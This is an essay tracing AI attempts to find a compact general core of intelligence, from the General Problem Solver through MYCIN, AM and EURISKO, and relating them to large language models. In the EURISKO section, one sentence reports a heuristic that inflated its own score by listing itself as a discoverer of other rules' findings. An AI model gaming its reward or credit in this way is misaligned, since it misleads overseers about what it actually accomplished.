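# Past searches for a general core of intelligence, and what they predict about large AI models

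## What a general core of intelligence would be, and how to recognise one

A general core of intelligence is a hypothetical mechanism, small enough to specify briefly, that would account for competence across many unrelated kinds of problem. Researchers in artificial intelligence have looked for one since about 1957, when Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built a program called the General Problem Solver. Later researchers looked for the core in an architecture, or in a formula for learning and acting. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text, now come closest to general ability. They grew out of a different line of work, and whether they contain such a core is an open question.

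A model that writes working software can also prove theorems. Perhaps one mechanism produces both skills, and would also work on tasks that nobody had in mind when they trained the model. Or perhaps the model learned programming from the many programs in its training text and proof from the many proofs, and the two skills have little in common.

Here, a *compact core* means a small mechanism, with a short description, that accounts for competence across many unrelated kinds of problem. The rival view, *accumulated competences*, is that general ability is the sum of many separately acquired skills and pieces of knowledge.

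A general core of intelligence has to explain why a system is capable, so an ingredient common to all intelligent systems is not necessarily a core. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon argued that any intelligent system must be able to store and manipulate symbols, and they compared this claim to the biological doctrine that all organisms consist of cells. But whales and ferns both consist of cells, and this does little to explain how whales dive. Newell and Simon denied that there is any single "intelligence principle", but they valued the search for general mechanisms because they thought it would be "surprising and unappealing" if programs for diverse tasks shared nothing except being symbol systems. Similarly, all of a language model's abilities run on the multiplication of large tables of numbers, but this is no evidence for a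 core because it does not explain why the model is good at anything.

### Problems as search

Judging what a small mechanism could do requires a way to describe problems independently of their subject matter. Newell and Simon used the *problem space*, which consists of the states a problem can be in, the operators that change one state into another, and the goal. Their approach dominated research on human problem solving for more than three decades, according to *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012).

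In solving the equation 7x + 2 = 3x + 14, the states are equations, beginning with this one. The operators apply the same addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to both sides. The goal is an equation with x alone on the left and a number on the right. A solver that compares the current equation with that form finds an unwanted 3x on the right and subtracts it from both sides, which gives 4x + 2 = 14. It then subtracts 2, divides by 4, and reaches x = 3 without a wrong step.

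In most problems, several operators look equally promising, and each leads to a state with several more. If every state offers *b* choices and the solution lies *d* steps away, there are *b* to the power *d* paths to consider. Ten choices at each of twelve steps give 10¹², or a trillion, paths. A machine that checks a million paths a second needs about eleven and a half days to check them all, and if the solution lies three steps further away, it needs about 32 years. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. Knowing which choices to ignore helps much more. If a solver can discard seven of the ten options at every state, only 3¹², or 531,441, paths remain, and the same machine can check them in about half a second.

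So much depends on where the knowledge that trims the tree comes from. Newell and Simon noted that chess programs of their day sometimes grew trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. The grandmasters saved effort mostly by considering very few moves at each point, and much less by looking fewer moves ahead. Newell and Simon traced this skill largely to separately learned chess patterns, something like 50,000 of them for a master, each tied to moves worth considering.

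A system with a large store of knowledge could still have a general core. *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983) distinguishes search through a problem space, where the number of possibilities explodes, from search through memory for knowledge to guide it, which need not explode because memory is structured for quick look-up. A small general mechanism might find and apply knowledge in every field, drawing on different knowledge in each. Whether such a system counts as having a general core depends on whether the mechanism or the stored knowledge explains its competence.

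### Generality, power and weak methods

*Generality* is how wide a range of problems a system can take on. *Power* is how hard a problem it can solve within that range, and how efficiently. A pocket calculator is powerful but has almost no generality. Newell recalled that AI researchers argued over the two from about 1965 to 1975. Early programs had each shown that a machine could do one hard task, such as chess or symbolic integration, but none had the common sense to handle trivial everyday problems. Researchers seeking generality therefore wrote programs for deliberately easy puzzles, such as how a monkey might reach some bananas, and these programs had little power.

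A *weak method* is a problem-solving procedure that needs little knowledge of the domain, so it applies widely but guides search poorly. Best-first search, for example, always continues from whichever state appears closest to the goal, and needs only a rough estimate of closeness. It works on route-finding and sliding-tile puzzles, but can waste most of its time on either if the estimate is bad. Newell and Simon contrasted weak methods with linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity when all the constraints are straight-line relationships. Mathematicians understand that structure so well that the computation may be long but never branches. Weak methods are used where no such theory exists, and they limit the explosive growth of the search without preventing it.

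Weak methods are the obvious candidates for a compact core because they are short and apply to nearly every problem. Laird and Newell, in *A Universal Weak Method* (1983), suggested that they may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems. But a procedure that fits every problem may be of little help with any hard one, and Newell himself came to believe that more general methods are less powerful.

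### Three places a core could sit

A core might be a fixed problem-solving method that a programmer writes once. Applying it to a new domain would then require only a description of the domain's states, operators and goals. The General Problem Solver was an attempt to build such a method.

The core might instead be a learning rule, a short procedure that starts with no skills and acquires them from experience. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), a podcast interview, Patel suggests that human evolution found something like this. The genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so it presumably encodes a way of learning, and most of the detail is filled in over a lifetime.

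The core might instead be in what a system has learned. Whatever the learning method, the trained system might contain one reusable way of reasoning or many special-purpose tricks.

A language model shows why a learning rule should be distinguished from what it produces, though people often confuse the two. The model is a long calculation whose result depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. According to course material from the University of New Mexico, each parameter begins as a random number, which training then adjusts billions of times by comparing the model's predictions with real text. In this stage, called *pretraining*, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more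 likely.

After pretraining, a model only continues text. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives two versions of one small model the same message, in which someone overwhelmed with work asks for advice. The version with only pretraining treats the message as a document to continue, because nothing has marked it as one side of a conversation. Further training on example answers changes that. This training uses nearly the same arithmetic as pretraining. The one crucial difference, according to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used software library for training networks, is that the model learns to predict only the answer, not the question. *Reinforcement learning* on tasks often follows. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check or another judge scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

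After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, but it can still adapt to a task using material in the input. This is called *in-context learning*. For example, if a capable model is shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and is then asked about 10, it will answer 21.

The learning rule is tiny. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, published a program in February 2026 that trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python, with no outside libraries. Karpathy writes in *microgpt* that the file holds everything the method requires and that "everything else is just efficiency." *microgpt demystifying llms* (2026) counts 4,192 parameters in the program's network, against hundreds of billions in the models that companies sell. Even a mid-sized model with 70 billion parameters, at the usual 16 bits each, fills 140 gigabytes. The 200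 lines are evidence of a compact core only in the learning rule, not in the weights. The line count also leaves out the training text, which may be the source of much of the generality. Patel cites 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, a model family from Meta.

The number of parameters gives only an upper limit on how complicated the learned procedure is, though. A network that correctly adds any two whole numbers below a thousand might hold a table of a million sums, or it might hold the method of carrying digits, spread wastefully over just as many weights. Theorists prefer to measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that does the job. Compression doesn't show how simple the procedure is either. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of weight for every token it was trained on. That is too little to store the text word for word,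 so the model must have found regularities, but they could be a few deep ones or a billion shallow ones.

In-context learning complicates things further, because the model that training produces can itself contain a second learning procedure. The 200-line program has no instructions for working out a rule from three examples in a prompt. If a model can do this, the ability is in its weights. If that ability turned out to be a single procedure that worked for every kind of task, it would be a good candidate for a compact core that no programmer wrote.

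### Taking the knowledge out

Karpathy thinks something like this has happened. He told Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things, collecting knowledge and building small circuits and algorithms that make the network intelligent. He thinks the knowledge may even hold models back, since they rely on it and do badly on tasks that go beyond what the internet covers. He would like researchers to remove much of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", which he describes elsewhere as a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

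The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* (2025), doubts that intelligence can be separated so neatly from knowledge. He writes that a version of himself that was equally clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb." The software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that a model may be able to use a technique only because it remembers examples of it, in which case deleting the examples deletes the technique. He also suggests that good reasoning may depend on broad abstractions that only large networks have room for. In that case, a core could exist without being compact, because a mechanism common to every kind of reasoning could still take a hundred billion numbers to write down.

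Experiments could narrow the disagreement. The two pictures lead to different expectations about *transfer*, which is improvement on one kind of task from training on another. They also differ on whether a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension, accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests, and on what researchers should find inside a network. The expectations in the table are about the result of learning, because a short learning rule is compatible with either column.

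Correlated scores are probably the weakest of these signs. A company that spends more on training gets a model that has seen more of everything, so its scores could rise together even if no two skills shared any mechanism. Transfer would be stronger evidence, but it is hard to demonstrate when the training text already covers most subjects people have written about. Real models may well fall between the two columns, which describe the extreme cases.

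| What to look at | Compact core | Accumulated competences |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to new domains | Training on one kind of task improves unrelated kinds, including kinds absent from the training data | Improvement stays close to the practised tasks and fades with distance from them |
| Shared internal machinery | Unrelated tasks depend on the same small set of circuits, and damage to it harms them all | Unrelated tasks depend on mostly different circuits, apart from those that handle input and output |
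| Correlated test scores | One general factor remains strong among models of similar size and training effort | Among such models, scores form clusters that follow what each model trained on |
| Cost of adding a domain | Low, since the new domain needs only its own facts and rules | High each time, since the new domain needs its own examples and practice |
| Removing knowledge | Recall of facts drops while reasoning mostly survives | Reasoning declines along with the knowledge |

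## The General Problem Solver, 1957 to 1969

In August 1956 the Logic Theorist produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem, one from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Newell, Simon and Shaw had given the program methods for only one subject, propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". According to John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), the three men next wanted a single system that would use a few general methods on many different tasks, roughly as people do, rather than a separate program for each subject, such as geometry or algebra.

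Work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, began in 1957. Newell and Simon had compared the Logic Theorist's behaviour with transcripts of people thinking aloud over logic exercises, and the two did not match well. The people paid more attention to the goal. They looked at what was still wrong with the current expression and searched for a rule that would fix it. This is called *means-ends analysis*. The solver finds a difference between the current state and the goal, then chooses an operator known to reduce it. Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of someone in Pittsburgh who needs to be in an office in California. The main difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, which a flight reduces. But the traveller can't board yet because they have no ticket and aren't at the airport, so each of these becomes a smaller problem to solve in the same way.

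That procedure contains nothing specific to travel. Newell later called GPS the first program with "pretensions to generality", because it separated its problem-solving methods from the description of any particular task.

### How the program worked

GPS had three types of goal. Each type had its own method, and the methods called on one another.

- **Transform** object A into object B. GPS matches the two. If they are the same, it has finished. Otherwise it selects the most difficult difference, sets up a goal to reduce it, and then tries to transform the result into B.
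- **Reduce** a difference. GPS looks in a *table of connections*, which lists the operators relevant to each kind of difference. It picks one and sets up a goal to apply it.
- **Apply** an operator. If the object meets the operator's conditions, GPS produces the new object. If not, it sets up a goal to reduce the mismatch, and afterwards tries the operator again.

*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) illustrates GPS with a small logic problem. GPS has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two expressions differ in the order of their parts and in one connective. The table links a difference in order to rules that swap the two sides of an "and" or an "or", and a difference in connective to a rule that rewrites "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q". GPS can reach the answer by swapping the sides of the "and", rewriting the implication, and then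 swapping the sides of the "or".

For each task, a person gave GPS a list of differences ranked by difficulty, and GPS worked on the most difficult one first. It also favoured subgoals that involved easier differences than the one it was trying to remove. Without a rule like this, a program that creates its own subgoals can easily keep returning to the same ones.

The general part of GPS was small. Newell put it at about 4,700 words of computer memory, or some 21 kilobytes on the IBM machines that ran it, though it also relied on a programming system of 7,000 words. The material specific to logic took another 2,100 words, and the material for a puzzle about missionaries and cannibals took 900. If the general part had explained the program's successes, GPS would have been a compact core of intelligence.

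### Two puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, A, B and C, with a stack of discs on A and the largest disc at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to C, one disc at a time, and may never put a disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the possible differences are that the large, middle or small disc is on the wrong peg. The programmer ranks these differences by disc size, with the large disc as the hardest.

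GPS therefore begins with the large disc, which is on A and belongs on C. It can't move until the two discs on top of it are both on B. The middle disc is the harder obstacle, so GPS tries to move it to B first and finds the small disc in the way. The small disc has to be clear of both A and B, so GPS moves it to C, and then moves the middle disc to B. The small disc is now on C, where the large one needs to go, so GPS moves it to B as well. The large disc then goes to C and stays there. GPS uses the same procedure to move the small disc to A, the middle disc to C and the small disc to C. It solves the puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible, and uses the differences to choose each one.

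The ranking mattered as much as the method. If the programmer had ranked the small disc hardest, GPS would have put it on C immediately, and could then have moved nothing else there without taking it off again. The programmer's ranking gave GPS the rule "deal with the largest disc first", which is most of what a person has to discover to solve the puzzle.

In another puzzle, the solver has a 5-gallon jug, an 8-gallon jug, a tap and a drain, and must get exactly 2 gallons into the smaller jug. The shortest solution takes four moves. The solver fills the small jug, empties it into the large one, fills the small jug again, and pours from it until the large one is full. The large jug has room for only 3 more gallons, so 2 gallons stay in the small one.

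The obvious difference to track is whether the small jug holds too little or too much water. Along the shortest solution, it alternates twice between too little and too much before it holds the right amount. After the first move, when it holds too much, pouring the water down the drain reduces the difference just as well as pouring it into the large jug, but using the drain returns the problem to its start. The differences therefore give almost no guidance, and Ernst and Newell (1967) report in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* that GPS more or less stumbled on the answer. It could succeed this way because only 26 combinations of water levels can arise. A program that tried moves blindly and avoided repeats would also have found the answer.

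### From three kinds of problem to eleven

Earlier versions of GPS had solved only three kinds of problem. George Ernst took over the program and, with Newell, studied how to widen its range. They kept its method fixed and extended the ways a person could describe a problem to it. By the end they had tried it on eleven tasks.

| Task | What GPS had to do |
|---|---|
| Missionaries and cannibals | Get three of each across a river in a two-person boat, with the missionaries never outnumbered on either bank |
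| Integration | Find the integral of a mathematical expression |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of discs from one peg to another |
| Theorem proving | Prove a theorem in predicate calculus, a logic that includes "all" and "some" |
| Father and sons | Get a father and two sons across a river in a boat that can carry the father or both sons, but not all three |
| Monkey and bananas | Reach the bananas by moving a box and climbing on it |
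| Three coins | Make three coins show the same face in exactly three moves, turning over two at a time |
| Parsing | Work out the grammatical structure of a sentence |
| Bridges of Königsberg | Cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once |
| Water jugs | Measure out 2 gallons with the 5- and 8-gallon jugs |
| Letter series | Find the pattern in a series of letters and continue it |

Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that no walk could cross each of Königsberg's bridges exactly once. A walker who enters a district by one bridge has to leave by another, so every district except the first and last needs an even number of bridges, but all four districts had an odd number. GPS could not find this proof, which covers all possible walks at once. Each state in its problem space was a single unfinished walk, so GPS could only continue searching for a route.

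In an essay for Carnegie Institute of Technology's *Computer Science 1966 Research Review* (1966), Newell explained why widening the program had been so laborious. Any search program must apply operators and recognise when it has reached the goal. Newell wrote that a program with only these two requirements would be easy to build and very general, but added that "it wouldn't be very good though." Means-ends analysis added five more requirements. GPS had to describe how two objects differ and how an object falls short of what an operator requires. It had to pick out operators that would help and operators that it could use. It also had to give identical objects a single name. Widening the program was laborious because every new way of stating a problem had to meet all seven requirements.

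Integration shows how this caused trouble. The original GPS could take only a specific expression as its goal, so a user would have had to know the answer before giving the program the problem. The natural goal is any expression with no integral signs left in it. A short routine could have checked for that and stopped GPS at the right point. But it would not have identified what was still wrong with an unfinished expression, which was the basis on which GPS chose its operators. Ernst had to find a way to describe a whole class of acceptable results that still allowed the program to extract differences.

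River-crossing puzzles needed a different extension. The early GPS stated its operators as patterns, such as the rule that turns A² − B² into (A − B)(A + B), and boat trips are awkward to describe this way. The 1963 version avoided this problem with a special routine for the missionaries puzzle. Ernst's version instead accepted a general description of moving *x* missionaries and *y* cannibals to the other bank, with *x* + *y* equal to 1 or 2. GPS then needed new processes for choosing useful values of *x* and *y*.

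All this work added no problem-solving power, according to Newell's essay, and "only maintained it in the face of increased generality." That slightly overstates the result, because Ernst and Newell report that the more general version could no longer solve many of the logic problems that an earlier version had solved.

The total of eleven tasks is also less impressive than it sounds, because at least two of them were very small. The three coins puzzle has only eight positions, and the missionaries puzzle has at most 32, including those the rules forbid. A simple exhaustive search would solve either instantly. The study showed that one program could accept very different problems, which was new, but it is poor evidence that means-ends analysis could solve hard ones.

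### What people still had to supply

Newell's guide describes about twenty lists and routines that a new task might need. Some only handled input and printing. Others contained most of what anyone would call understanding of the task: the operators, the routine that compared two objects and named their differences, the ranking of those differences, and the table of connections. Ohlsson points out that someone had to make this table afresh for each type of task. That was awkward for a theory of how people solve unfamiliar problems, since people could hardly have learned the table from experience if the problems were new to them.

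Before GPS could work on a problem, somebody had to decide what counted as a state. In the missionaries puzzle, it is enough to know how many of each group are on each bank and where the boat is. Treating the six people as individuals gives 128 arrangements of people and boat, against 32 if the solver only counts the people in each group, and obscures that many of the 128 are equivalent. The person who described the puzzle to GPS had already made this simplification. As Laird and Rosenbloom note, GPS never addressed how to find a suitable problem space.

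Newell recognized this in the 1966 essay, where he wrote that practically all the successes of problem-solving programs so far had come from an investigator who chose a task, discovered a good problem space for it and then programmed a computer to search that space.

In one of his examples, a line of soldiers must all fire at the same moment after a general at one end gives a signal. Each soldier can communicate only with his immediate neighbours and has only a small, fixed number of internal states, however long the line is. The problem is to find one table of rules that works for a line of any length. Robert Balzer, at Carnegie, worked out by hand an eight-state table that synchronises the line in the shortest possible time.

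Balzer also wrote programs to search for such tables by adding one rule at a time. With eight states, a soldier and his two neighbours can be in 512 combinations, each of which can lead to any of eight new states. That allows up to 8⁵¹² tables, a number with more than 460 digits. The programs showed that four states are too few. They also found variants of the eight-state table, but only after Balzer had given them much of his own solution. He had found it by thinking about signals that travel along the line, reflect off the ends and meet, rather than by searching through tables, and he managed to give the programs only part of this approach.

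Changing the problem space can help even more. Saul Amarel, a visitor from the RCA laboratories, began with a method of proving theorems in propositional logic that had 16 operators and required a lot of search. He noticed that certain steps always went together and combined them into larger moves, each of which removed a connective such as "implies". He also discarded redundant expressions. In the new space, the search became what Newell called "an inexorable downhill slide toward a decision." Amarel found this space himself, which left the program little to search for.

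These cases are strong evidence against GPS as a compact core of intelligence. GPS starts work only after someone has supplied a representation of the problem. If a good representation can remove most of the search, GPS explains only part of the resulting competence, and perhaps the smaller part. A general core would also have to find good representations, or at least improve bad ones.

Means-ends analysis was not universal among people either. Ohlsson cites a 1974 study in which James Greeno found that people solve the missionaries puzzle in short runs of forward moves, without the stack of subgoals that GPS would build. This finding doesn't rule out means-ends analysis for machines, and the planning program STRIPS adopted it. But psychologists came to treat it as one weak method among several, and Laird and Newell later tried to derive all of these methods from a single universal method.

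### Generality against power

In a 1969 article on ill-structured problems, Newell argued that methods become more general by losing power. *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* describes the article's aim as a theory in which every problem-solving method is an improvement on generate-and-test, the basic procedure of producing candidates and checking each one.

To illustrate the argument, suppose that a lock's combination is a whole number between one and a million. Generate-and-test opens any such lock, but may need a million tries. Now suppose that the lock also indicates whether each guess is too high or too low. A burglar can start in the middle and halve the range with each guess, which takes at most 20 tries. Halving is far more powerful than generate-and-test, but it is useless on an ordinary lock. Each condition that a method places on its problems rules some out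 but gives the method something to exploit in the rest, so a method with no conditions has nothing to exploit.

Theorem proving fits this pattern. Newell recalled that a program by the logician Hao Wang did much better than the Logic Theorist because Wang had built in results from mathematical logic. AI researchers replied that they had been trying to find out how people prove theorems, not to build the best theorem prover. That was a fair defence of the research, but it conceded that Wang's built-in knowledge made his program more powerful.

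Douglas Lenat, whom Ohlsson also discusses, noticed in 1983 that rules of thumb do not always become less useful as they become more general. "Push the red button at the left front corner" is very helpful for one brand of projector, and "Find the power button and press it" helps with almost any electrical device. The second rule restricted to projectors is worse than either, because it is no more precise than the general version and applies to fewer machines. A rule can therefore become less general without becoming more useful, and Newell's argument is about conditions that a method exploits.

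In Newell's account, neither side won the dispute over power and generality. By 1975 researchers had moved from easy puzzles to large practical problems and to expert systems, which got their power from specialised knowledge. Work on powerful search programs, such as those for chess, had never stopped.

Newell's argument compares one method with another, but a program can hold more than one. A burglar who knows both ways of opening a lock can try a number, see whether the lock gives a hint, and choose accordingly. The combination is as general as generate-and-test and, where there are hints, almost as fast as halving. It takes longer to describe than either method alone. That hardly matters with two methods, but a program with separate methods for thousands of domains would be a case of accumulated competences. The argument therefore rules out only a small, fixed method that is both very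 general and very powerful without specific knowledge from somewhere else.

Such knowledge could come from learning. A program could begin by guessing at random, recording its guesses and how each lock responds. After enough locks, it might find that the responses depend on whether the guess is too high, and start halving the range without having been given that method. Newell's trade-off would still hold for the halving method, which works only on locks that give hints. It would not limit the learning procedure in the same way, because that procedure could acquire a different method for a different kind of lock. But the program would need plenty of practice, and the locks would need to have something in common.

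In *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver*, Newell and Simon (1959) considered how GPS might learn. An obvious thing for it to learn was which operators reduce which differences. But when Ernst extended the program to eleven tasks, people still had to supply its knowledge of each one, and it would have solved the Tower of Hanoi the same way however many times it had solved it before.

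## Knowledge instead of method: expert systems and Cyc

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, decided that the knowledge people had to supply to programs like GPS was the important part. In 1965, Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began work at Stanford on DENDRAL, a program designed only to work out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into.

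A chemist with a mass spectrum often knows which atoms a molecule contains, but not how they connect. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 different molecules, while 20 carbons and 42 hydrogens can form 366,319. DENDRAL could list the possible structures systematically. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* that DENDRAL often found structures missing from lists that chemists had published as complete.

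Chemical knowledge made the list short enough to be useful. A ketone, for example, contains a carbon-oxygen group of mass 28, and the molecule tends to break on one side of this group or the other. Each break can produce a fragment that includes the group, so the masses of these two fragments add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. Butanone has a mass of 72, and its two fragments have masses of 43 and 57, which add up to 100. A pair like this was a strong hint that DENDRAL should consider ketones. The program then predicted a spectrum for each remaining candidate and compared it with the real one.

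Feigenbaum concluded that a program's competence comes mainly from specific knowledge of its subject, and that the procedure for using this knowledge can be simple. He and Lenat later called this the *knowledge principle*. Lenat (1980) wrote in *The Nature of Heuristics* that "the power lies in the knowledge, not in the inference engine", where the inference engine is the part of a program that applies its knowledge. On this view, there is no compact core worth looking for, and general ability would have to come from accumulating competence in many subjects.

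### MYCIN

The best-known test of the idea was MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on treating blood infections and, later, meningitis. Its medical knowledge consisted of about 500 if-then rules. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives RULE036 as an example: if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

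The 0.6 is a *certainty factor*, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN multiplies it by the certainty of the rule's weakest condition. If the doctor is sure of the stain and the shape but gives "anaerobic" only 0.5, *Bacteroides* gets a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A second rule supporting the same conclusion closes part of the remaining gap to certainty. According to *Details of the Consultation System*, strengths X and Y combine to give X + Y(1 − X), so a second strength of 0.4 would raise 0.3 to 0.58.

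MYCIN used its rules by *backward chaining*, which starts from a conclusion that the program would like to establish and looks for rules that could establish it. A consultation began like this:

1. The top rule, RULE092, recommends treatment if the patient has an organism that requires therapy. MYCIN doesn't yet know whether this is so.
2. RULE090 links the need for therapy to significant disease. MYCIN now needs to know whether the organism is significant.
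3. According to RULE038, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. MYCIN now needs to know where the sample came from.
4. No rule can infer this, so MYCIN asks the doctor, who answers "blood".

Blood is normally sterile, so the organism is probably significant. MYCIN could then try to identify the organism, using RULE036 among others, and finally choose a drug. Two procedures controlled this process, and neither contained any medical knowledge. One checked a rule's conditions in turn, and the other found any missing fact by trying more rules or asking the user. GPS had turned an operator's unmet conditions into subgoals in much the same way.

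Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared the program with physicians in 1979. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The treatment the patient had actually received counted as the tenth prescription for each case. Eight experts from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

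| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most experts (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
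| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it was only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, and with just ten cases that lead means little. The result does show that the program could match specialists on this task, and it did so without prescribing a wide range of drugs. The doctors who had treated the patients gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. Scores were low for everyone partly because the judges disagreed with each other. In one of the cases that counted against MYCIN, it prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the judges, while the other four wanted to add a second drug.

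Yu and colleagues credited MYCIN's performance largely to its knowledge of meningitis, which was more complete than most physicians', and to its never forgetting a rare disease. This is good evidence for Feigenbaum's thesis within one narrow subject. But MYCIN did not become a working tool, and Buchanan later described it in *Expert Systems* as a classic that was not in active use.

### The engine without the medicine

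Since the engine contained no medicine, MYCIN's builders could remove the medical rules and offer the rest, which they called EMYCIN, to people in other fields. *The Emycin Manual* (van Melle, Scott and colleagues) describes a system that supplied the backward chaining, the handling of uncertainty and explanations of its reasoning, while the user supplied the rules. *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (van Melle, 1979) reports that people had used EMYCIN to build consultation programs in several areas of medicine and one of engineering. The engineering program, SACON, helped engineers choose a method for analysing a structure.

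EMYCIN was small, reusable and fairly general, although it suited only consultations in which a program asks questions and then gives advice. But it was hardly a core of intelligence, because it could not give any advice without rules. The 500 medical rules were no help with structural engineering. Each new subject needed its own rules, as one would expect if intelligence is an accumulation of competences.

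The rules were hard to obtain. Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* calls the need to extract an expert's knowledge and put it into usable form a "well-known and crucial bottleneck". Experts find it hard to state the rules of thumb they use, and as Lenat points out, these hardly ever appear in textbooks or journals. The rules that experts did state could also leave out the understanding behind them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's rules were condensed versions of models of disease that the program did not contain. For instance, one rule kept it from recommending tetracycline for young children, because the drug discolours growing teeth. MYCIN had no knowledge of teeth, so it could not have worked out when a doctor might sensibly make an exception.

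### Heuristics that look for heuristics

Lenat wanted to avoid the bottleneck by removing the expert and letting the program discover its own knowledge. A first attempt, AM (1976), explored elementary mathematics. It began with 100 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for creating new concepts and judging how interesting they were.

One heuristic was to take an operation on two things and see what happens when both are the same. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Another was to look at extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with exactly two are the primes, and those with exactly three, such as 4, 9, 25 and 49, turn out to be the squares of the primes.

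In its longest run, which lasted a couple of hours, AM defined several hundred concepts, about half of them reasonable. It found the natural numbers, arithmetic and primes. It also found that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, and it arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM found patterns in examples and rated which were worth pursuing, but it didn't prove any of these results.

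AM then began to run out of discoveries, because it had reached number theory with heuristics about sets, which guided it badly there. For example, it defined the set of numbers that are both odd and even, which is empty. Lenat added some concepts from plane geometry, but AM soon ran out of discoveries there too. Each new field seemed to need its own heuristics, so Lenat decided to treat heuristics as one more field for a program to explore. If this had worked, a modest starting set of heuristics might have grown into expertise in any subject, and that set would have been a serious candidate for a compact core of intelligence.

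The successor program, EURISKO, took six years. At first, according to Lenat, nearly every heuristic it produced by altering old ones was useless or worse. Each heuristic was a block of code sometimes more than a page long, and a random change to code that long usually breaks it. Lenat gradually divided the heuristics into small labelled parts, each with a narrow purpose, until the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3. Changes then often produced something sensible.

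EURISKO's most famous success was in a war game with more than 100 pages of rules. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Most entrants in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large, heavily armed ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

Many of EURISKO's ideas exploited loopholes in the game's rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat entered 146 concepts about the game by hand. During 1,300 hours of computing, he checked the results about every 12 hours, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%.

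In chip design, the program also found a compact device that performs two logical operations at once. It did less well in mathematics, where about 500 hours of running produced 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. One early heuristic got nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something good.

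Lenat's explanation for AM's early success makes it less impressive. AM stored each concept as a short program in LISP, a language whose design owes much to mathematical logic. Many mathematical ideas are short in LISP, so small changes to one often give another. For instance, replacing "set" with "list" in a program that recognises a set of sets gives a program that recognises a list of lists. AM was exploring short LISP programs, and it was lucky that so many of them meant something. As its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, fewer of the programs it tried were meaningful. Lenat also conceded that the discovery of arithmetic was not very significant, since AM had started with the "bag", a collection that can contain the same item several times, which is a natural way to represent numbers being added.

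The representation therefore already partly contained some of the results, much as a person had done part of GPS's work by choosing its problem space. Lenat and Brown accept this in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* and give representation a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) were more critical in *AM*, complaining that AM's techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance. By the time of Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987), it was clear that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed AM.

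### Cyc

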